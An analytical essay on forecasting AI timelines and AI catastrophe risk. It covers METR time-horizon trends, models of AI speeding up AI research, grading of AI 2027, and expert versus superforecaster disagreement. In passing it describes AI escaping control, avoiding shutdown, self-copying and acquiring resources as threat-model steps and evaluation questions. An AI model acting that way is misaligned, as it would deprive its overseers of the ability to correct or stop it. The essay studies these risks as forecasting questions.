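AI Futures Project has acknowledged the error in the graph but kept the superexponential curve, on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the trend must eventually go to infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when, which a forecast of a date requires. By August 2026 the group was saying that the method had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement over this question. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways of setting the threshold for an Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue.

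#### Benchmarks and real work

A trend may also track the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own researchers' work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark by 20 months at the faster doubling time and nearly three years at the slower one. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that the benchmark trend also overstates how fast horizons on real work are lengthening.

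The group's own rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's trend begins in 2019, so the rule gives it even odds of lasting until about 2033. In its usual mathematical form, the rule also gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of ending within the next two years. That chance is too high for very high confidence in an extrapolated date, though a trend can end by speeding up as well as by slowing down. Todd's March 2025 figures for where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026 turned out too low.

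### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI helps to build better AI, progress should accelerate and the slow half of a timeline distribution should shrink. Kwa's model, which has only 8 inputs, shows how this works. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks in AI research almost instantly, and people still do the rest, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

A quarter of the tasks gives a speed-up of 1.33, half gives 2, and 99% gives 100. Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. He assumed that f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, so that

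f/(1 − f) = (E/E₅₀)^v

where E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly extra capability turns into automation. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% multiplies the left side by 99, so effective compute must grow by a factor of 99 to the power 1/v, which is about 1,000 at one end of the range and 240 million at the other.

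At the growth rates Kwa assumed for early 2026, 2.6-fold a year for computing power and 5-fold for software, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. Automation then takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years to rise from 50% to 99%, or 9.3 years if it starts at 25% and proceeds at the slower pace. These figures leave out the acceleration and the later slowdown in computing power, so they are not Kwa's forecast, which has a median in 2032. But they show that changing two guesses about automation can move the date from late 2028 to spring 2035. Kwa says he built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates.

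#### The November update

The AI Futures Project's November forecast rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |
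| Straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing speed-up per point on an index of benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the AI researcher Tom Davidson, if software alone can drive runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

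The methods give dates that are close together on the calendar, but the latest is about six times as far from 10 November 2026 as the earliest. Most of the methods also start from figures about one company, so they share much of their evidence. When the forecasters also required their model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the February date moved later because the remaining runs were growing more slowly.

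According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) METR also gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. The forecasters' dates depend heavily on the true value within that range and on how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

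Tadepalli attributes about as much of the speed-up to extra computing power for experiments as to AI's help, and he thinks that staff overstate that help. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the speed-up were even 7-fold, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. That figure fits a rule under which research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that working 7 times as fast takes 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. Progress as a whole would then be only 10–12% faster. Tadepalli thinks that the true figure is higher, but not by much.

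His comparison is less damaging than it looks, because OpenAI asked its researchers to compare the latest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that already helped them. Their answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. METR also treated the Anthropic polls as very loose evidence. Still, if experiments at Anthropic had twice the computing power that past trends would suggest, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. The evidence for some acceleration due to AI is much stronger than the evidence for the figure of 1.7, on which the February date depends.

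### Dating a near event

In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, a rapid takeoff begins 21 months after publication. If real progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff begins after 32 months, in December 2027. At 90% of the pace, it begins in March 2027. Because the milestone is near, even this large uncertainty about pace changes the date by only nine months, so forecasters who think the milestone is near can justify a narrow range of dates.

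But forecasters disagree about how near the milestone is. In the group's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, the three authors' medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, while their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. They roughly agreed on when it would happen if nothing important was missing, but differed by as much as forty years on how long it might take if something was. A forecaster can't justify a short tail by saying the milestone is near, because the tail consists of the cases in which it isn't.

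Mowshowitz accepts most of the November evidence and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He also points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contained enough numbers to be graded. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each category of prediction equally gives 58–66%. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.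 Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up.

One of the largest misses was on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical *AI 2027* run of the group's old model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve on the published graph.

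Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace isn't strong evidence that its forecasters were overprecise. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) now explains that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Someone who thinks a scenario is faster than 80% of the possibilities should expect reality to lag behind it. Readers who took it as a sharp prediction read in more precision than the forecasters claimed, which is a risk of telling a story with dates in it.

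During 2026 the gap narrowed, and by November the group judged that AI's acceleration of research was ahead of the story, though it had been one of the measures furthest behind in the earlier grading. Either the effect grew enormously within a year or one of the two measurements is poor, and probably both are partly true. The leaders of AI companies, whose forecasts were the most aggressive, have a similar record. Todd found that, over the past 18 months, it would have worked well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to eighteen months.

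### Ord's case for breadth

Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, published in March 2026 before most of these events, mainly argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead a reasonable person to a broad distribution over timelines rather than a short or long timeline.

Ord's main premise is that too many informed people disagree. A person who settles on a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally capable people see the question more clearly than she does, but Ord says that happens half the time. Many of those people come from other fields and bring evidence and rules of thumb that no one person can judge. When he wrote the essay, forecasts ranged from Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" to a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, from Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil.

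One objection is that these people aren't all equally qualified to judge this question. The AI Futures Project thinks most experts haven't thought deeply about when AGI will arrive, and cites how much question wording changed the answers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. That seems right about busy researchers filling in a questionnaire, but it doesn't apply to Erdil or to others who have built their own models and still expect a long wait.

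Ord also argues that there isn't enough evidence to pin down the date. This argument weakens as evidence arrives, but the November evidence mostly concerns the automation of AI research. There is little more evidence than there was in March about the step from there to AI that transforms the world, which is the milestone Ord forecasts.

Finally, Ord points out that even people known for short timelines have wide distributions. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for TED-AI ran from 2027 to after 2050, and he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, his most likely year. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their distributions had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's earlier. Epoch AI's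 2023 collection of leading estimates had no 80% interval shorter than 50 years.

This was a good argument against anyone who cited Kokotajlo as a reason to be sure of 2027, but it has become outdated faster than the others. By August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the Automated Coder spanned just over three years, though that is an earlier milestone. The argument also can't show that a wide distribution is correct, only that short timelines don't require a narrow one.

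### Uncertainty inside a model and about it

When a forecaster runs a model many times with different inputs, the spread of dates reflects uncertainty about those inputs. It leaves out the chance that the equations are wrong or the input ranges are unreasonable. Two forecasts show how large this omitted uncertainty can be.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it, with a median of 2050. Her estimate of the computing power spanned many powers of ten. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years makes training 16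 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 33,000 times as efficient.

Retrospectives on the report attribute its late date mainly to this input. The method held up much better than the date. A later model by Davidson used the same approach and predicted AGI in 2040, and when forecasters update it with the faster progress that followed, the median falls in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Cotra's distribution was very wide, but the width came from uncertainty about a different input, which did nothing to correct a confident mistake about this one.

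The AI Futures Project's revision of its model at the end of 2025 illustrates the other kind of mistake, an error in a model's structure. With median inputs, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the rebuilt model predicted one in December 2031. About one of the five extra years came from new estimates of the inputs, and another from slower growth in computing power and staff. Two came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, partly because the old model included an unnoticed assumption that software progress never gets harder, and partly because it had a bug. The last year came from adding the computing power that experiments need. The group says these corrections changed its views more than all the new evidence in the months between the two models.

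Measured from April 2025, the rebuild made the wait nearly four times as long, or about twice as long as in the old model's exponential version. If undiscovered mistakes typically change a model's waiting time by a factor of two in either direction, allowing for them would raise Marta's width ratio from 1.6 to 2.8, but Joel's only from 4 to 5.3. Uncertainty about the model widens a narrow forecast by a much larger proportion than a broad one, because it soon exceeds the uncertainty inside the narrow model.

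The corrections may also have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, the old model's date for a superhuman coder will look more accurate than the corrected model's, despite the bug. Fixing a real mistake doesn't guarantee a more accurate forecast when other mistakes remain, possibly in the opposite direction.

#### When evidence surprises the model

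The November update kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% did. Filtering runs this way is the right way to update on evidence if the model is correct. But a result that was very unlikely under the model is also evidence against the model, and filtering doesn't account for that.

Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of the model in August. What METR then reported had a 4% chance under the model and a 20% chance under all the alternatives together, including the possibility that the measurement is inflated. Her confidence in the model should fall to 0.8 × 4% divided by (0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20%), or about 44%. If the filtered model then gives a 90% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and the alternatives give 30%, her overall chance is about 57%. She has good reason to think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely by then,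 but not to adopt the filtered model's date of February 2027.

The group seems to have done something similar by judgement. Its members say only that the milestone will "likely" come in 2027, although their filtered model has a median near the start of that year. They also looked into why the model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusions. Until they do, the spread of the filtered runs can't measure how much they know.

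### When disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord is right that disagreement is evidence, but how much it should widen a distribution depends on why forecasters disagree. Suppose Marta comes to think that Joel is as likely as she is to have the right distribution, and averages the two. Her quartiles move only slightly, from 8 and 12.5 years away to about 7 and 14.3, but her chance of a wait longer than 20 years rises from 2% to 13%. Taking a broader forecaster seriously makes the most difference in the tails, which matter for planning around unusually early or late arrival.

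Averaging her forecast with Joel's is the right response if one of them has the right picture and she can't tell who. It is too cautious if each of them holds part of the evidence, because she could ask Joel for his and make a sharper forecast than either had alone. She needn't average at all if they disagree because he defines the milestone differently or hasn't seen something she has. The LEAP experts gave their median of 2050 in the spring of 2026, so a forecaster who relies on the autumn's evidence can fairly discount that median to the extent she thinks the new evidence would have changed the experts' minds.

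Doubts about the step from automated AI research to TED-AI are a reason to widen a forecast of TED-AI, but they give little reason to widen a forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher. So a person could reasonably hold a narrow distribution for the earlier milestone and a very broad one for the later one.

### When breadth wastes evidence

A forecaster can use a broad distribution to avoid thinking about the evidence. Ord gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. Suppose a reader adopted his figure in March, the speed of AI progress has since doubled, and she thinks such a doubling is four times as likely if transformative AI will arrive that soon as if it won't. Her probability should rise from 1 in 5 to 1 in 2. If she still says 1 in 5 because nobody knows, she is ignoring the doubling.

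The choice between narrow and broad timelines affects people's plans. Ord used his figure to argue that people should still start projects that take five years to produce results, such as writing a book, because a 1 in 5 chance of finishing too late leaves 80% of the expected value. If that chance were 1 in 2, the same project would keep only half. The loss would no longer be small, though the project might still be the best option.

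Ord himself warns that a minister who hears that the range is wide may feel free to pick whichever date suits him, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Mowshowitz starts from much shorter timelines but gives nearly the same advice. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails should nothing happen in 2027.

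One can often tell a considered broad distribution from a lazy one by how the forecaster responds to new evidence. A coherent forecaster's expected movement equals the uncertainty she expects to lose, so someone who gives a range of 3 to 100 years should expect to revise it a great deal as the date gets closer. She should be able to name the measurements that would change her forecast, such as repeated trials of how much AI speeds up researchers, which Kwa lists among the best ways to improve his model. If nothing that could happen in the next two years would change her distribution, its width isn't a sign of humility.

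## Probabilities of catastrophe close to zero or one

Forecasters claim more certainty the closer their probabilities are to 0 or 1. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 0.1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Joel thinks the chance is 3%. Both think extinction is very unlikely, but Marta claims to be much surer, because her odds against it are 999 to 1 and Joel's are about 32 to 1. She is overprecise if the events she gives a 0.1% chance happen noticeably more often than one time in a thousand. Someone who gives 99.9% is exactly as sure as Marta and can be overprecise in the same way.

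People often put a range around such a number, such as "3%, but it could be 1% to 10%". The 3% should already reflect everything the forecaster doesn't know, so the range doesn't make the forecast less certain. It makes sense only as a description of where she expects her number to go as she learns more. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's estimates, made in May and June, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

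Suppose a panelist accepts both figures, gives rapid progress a 1 in 4 chance and treats every other case as slow. Her probability today is 4%, and by the end of 2030 she expects it to be either 2% or 10%. That update would remove only about 3% of her uncertainty, measured by the drop she expects in p(1 − p).

As one reader explained in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the narrow 95% intervals published for extinction risk in the 2022 tournament show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median. They don't show how unsure any forecaster was. The band around the average in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI is similar.

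### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The table shows median probabilities from the 2022 tournament and a smaller 2023 follow-up, as reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| Event caused by AI | More worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 (2022) | 3% | 0.38% |
| At least 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 (2022) | 12% | 2.13% |
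| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (2023, at the start) | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (2023, at the end) | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 (2023) | 32% | 1% |
| Any of several very bad outcomes by 2100 (2023) | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years (2023) | 40% | 30% |

In 2022 the AI experts were more worried than the superforecasters. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. People who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that their estimates partly reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

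The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In a follow-up in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether more time and better arguments would close the gap. They brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. Participants read, argued online and held video calls in pairs, and by the end each side could summarise the other's case well. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction,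 or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below a trillion dollars a year for a million years.

The medians barely converged, and the discussion caused little of the change that did occur. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

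The sceptics were nearly certain only about the specific event they were asked about. Their median probability for any of the very bad outcomes by 2100, which include a halving of the population and widespread misery, was about 60 times their median for existential catastrophe. Over a thousand years, the two groups almost agreed. Both also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software and that companies would be slow to deploy AI. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% by 2100 therefore depends partly on their view about timing.

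### Arguments from base rates and from novelty

The sceptics start from how rarely anything like extinction happens. If humans have lived for about 300,000 years, they have survived some 3,000 centuries, so someone who knew nothing else might put the chance of extinction in any one century at about 1 in 3,000, or 0.03%. Marta's 0.1% is three times that. But this calculation covers only dangers that were present all along, such as asteroids and volcanoes, and leaves out AI more capable than people, which did not exist in any of those centuries.

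Sceptics also argue that extinction requires a long chain of events. AI would have to become far more capable than people, acquire goals that conflict with human survival, escape control and then kill people in every remote place. Five steps that each have a 25% chance, given the ones before, have a combined probability of 0.1%, compared with 17% if each step has a 70% chance. Moderate disagreement about each step could explain most of the gap between those figures. A sceptic who estimates the steps separately may also get too low a total, since an AI that has escaped control would probably find the later steps easier.

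The concerned participants instead think that many things have to go right for people to survive alongside much smarter machines. They argue that most goals would give an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, and that nobody knows how to give it safe goals. If survival needs five things to go right and each has a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 17% and the chance of catastrophe 83%. The same arithmetic can push a forecast towards 0 or 1, depending on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. But none of the 22 participants came close to 1. The highest forecast was 65% at the start and 55% at the end.

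The concerned group had its own base rate, the disappearance of large mammals from most continents after humans arrived. But one of its members lowered a forecast after learning more about how often species had died out since humans arose. Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everybody or that people would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

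A forecaster with a very low number also has to allow for the chance that her starting point is wrong. Suppose Marta would say 0.1% if the sceptics are right and 20% if the concerned group is right. If she gives the concerned group even a 1 in 20 chance of being right, her overall probability is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. To end up at 0.12%, she would have to give them a chance of about 1 in 1,000. That is a lot of confidence to have in one side of a dispute between informed people who understand each other's arguments. Someone who starts at 20% and gives the sceptics a 1 in 20 chance moves only to about 19%.

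A sceptic can object that under this rule anybody could raise her estimate by making an alarming claim, however weak the grounds. This is a good objection to giving every view a fixed minimum weight, but it doesn't justify giving this view a weight of 1 in 1,000. Several sceptics seemed less dismissive than you would expect from their forecasts. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and many found their own forecasts worryingly high.

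### Counting unlikely events that happened

The most direct way to test a forecaster's very low probabilities is to collect all the events they gave less than 5% and count how many happened. The superforecasters gave 2.3% to AI achieving a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which did happen, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the 38 resolved questions concerned unlikely events that did not. If a calibrated forecaster gives 2% to each of twenty independent events, there is a 33% chance that at least one will happen, so one such surprise is weak evidence of overprecision.

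By the same arithmetic, a few resolved questions can't distinguish Marta's 0.1% from Joel's 3%. Suppose both give these probabilities to each of a series of similar, independent events. Each time an event doesn't happen, the odds favouring Marta over Joel rise by a factor of 0.999/0.97, or about 1.03. Ten such results multiply the odds by 1.3, thirty by 2.4, and about a hundred by 20. If an event does happen, the odds shift towards Joel by a factor of 30, which offsets the evidence from about 115 events that didn't happen.

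If humanity reaches 2100, its survival will favour Marta's forecast by a factor of only 1.03, and the next few years will provide even less evidence. The median LEAP expert puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by the end of 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. If none has occurred by then, the odds between those two figures will shift by less than 1%. Both forecasts make a calm period very likely, so one can't justify great confidence that the risk is tiny.

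It is also unclear whether people mean the very small numbers they give. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, asking for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in ...") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. A staff member of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, since experts had thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the experts' estimates had fallen by a factor of only a thousand, their 3% would have become 0.003%. Nobody has measured the effect on them.

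*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends that forecasters practise on simulated worlds where they have to give probabilities below 1%. A simulation can run thousands of times, so it could at least show whether someone can tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

### Track records on other questions

In the tournament, people who forecast well in the short run did not tend to give higher or lower risks for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

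This rules out a strong connection but not a moderate one. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15. The questions ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, and someone can know those subjects well without knowing anything special about the dangers of AI.

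The result weakens two common arguments. Superforecasters' general record doesn't show that their 0.38% is better than the experts' 3%, because the more accurate participants didn't favour low numbers. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks don't show that 3% is right either, since a person can correctly expect rapid progress and be wrong about where it leads. One reader of the tournament announcement noted that Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd, which had both done very well in another forecasting contest, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. But he cautioned that the sample was tiny and that he might have noticed the pattern because it suited his views.

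The next tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would mainly be evidence about timelines, because the sceptics in the follow-up study already expected very capable AI this century and still gave a very low risk of catastrophe.

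### Questions that should change a forecast

Rosenberg and colleagues tried to find near-term questions that bear more directly on the risk. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the best into 33 questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. For each, a participant gave the chance c that the answer would be yes and the probability p₁ she would then give to existential catastrophe. Her probability after a no, p₀, follows from her current probability p:

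p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

For example, a concerned participant at 25% might see a 20% chance of some reassuring development that would lower her forecast to 6.2%. If it didn't happen, her forecast would have to rise to 29.7%. Learning whether the development happened would give her about 5% as much information as learning whether the catastrophe occurs, and for half of the concerned participants, no question on the list gave more. For the typical sceptic, the best question gave about 10%. Sceptics could not expect large increases often, because a coherent person at 0.1% has at most a one in ten chance of reaching 1%.

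The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%. After a yes, the median sceptic would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Concerned participants disagreed about what a yes would mean, because some thought that catching these abilities in a test would be reassuring. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned person, learning the answer should shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that expected narrowing comes from concerned people lowering their probability of catastrophe after a no.

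A yes would still be strong evidence about the forecasters, favouring the concerned group's view of AI by 25 to 1. A no would favour the sceptics' view by only about 1.3 to 1. How much either result tells us about 2100 depends on whether the people who are right about the first event are also right about the second. The Forecasting Research Institute observes in its summary of the study that people who disagree this much probably can't find one question that would settle the matter, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less.

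The two groups would also be swayed by different people. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. Sceptics cared more about whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more in 2030. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, and the concerned group gave it 30%. A coherent forecaster whose estimate is 0.38% should have at most about an 8% chance of later reaching 5%, so the concerned group was in effect predicting that superforecasters would turn out to have been overprecise.

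#### Do the promised changes follow?

A test of this kind works only if people change their forecasts as they said they would, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they do. One question asked whether AI would kill people in two separate events by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk to 37%. When the group considered the question again for about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. One person answered 90% that time, and another answered 6%.

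Concerned participants also said their forecasts would change little if governments adopted particular policies. But three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of government and public attention to AI. One concerned participant went from 60% to 30% in two months, partly for this reason. That change alone accounts for more than a third of the total squared movement that a coherent forecaster at 60% should expect by the time the outcome is known.

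One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%. If the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November meets the question's terms, then by the participants' own earlier estimates, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe should now be about 0.12%, and the concerned group's should have fallen slightly. The researchers could check this by asking the same 22 people for their current probabilities. If the sceptics now say 2%, either something else changed their minds or they misjudged how they would react.

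### Predicting other people's answers

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring, a method that could give forecasters feedback much sooner. The organisers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. They can score the teams as soon as both have answered, even on a question about the year 2100.

The method is meant to make people report their best guess about the truth. If both teams have studied the same evidence carefully and cannot communicate, each team's best clue to the other's answer is its own estimate. This works only if the organisers prevent teams from agreeing on an answer in advance and from scoring well by choosing an obvious number without thinking. The second condition is hard to meet for AI risk now that earlier medians are public. A team that wrote down 0.38% for extinction might score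 quite well.

The three researchers call such scores a "silver standard", as opposed to the gold standard of scoring against real outcomes. They want organisers to trust these scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or help predict things that can be checked. On short-run questions, the two kinds of score are highly correlated. But this doesn't show that they agree about extinction, where no outcome can correct a mistake that both teams share. Suppose that every member of both teams relies too heavily on base rates and says 0.4% when the evidence supports 3%. Each team will predict the other almost perfectly. Someone who sees the mistake will score worse if she reports 3%, so she has an incentive to report 0.4% instead.

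In the 2022 tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges in general. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think roughly as they do, so someone with unusually high estimates would predict the group's answers badly even if those estimates were right. Comparing only people whose own estimates were equally far from the group's median would help to separate the two explanations.

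Organisers could reduce shared mistakes by having each team predict the forecasts of a group that disagrees with it. This would show whether the sceptics understand the concerned group, and the follow-up study suggests that they mostly do. But a sceptic's correct prediction that the other side will say 20% would not show whether 20% is right.
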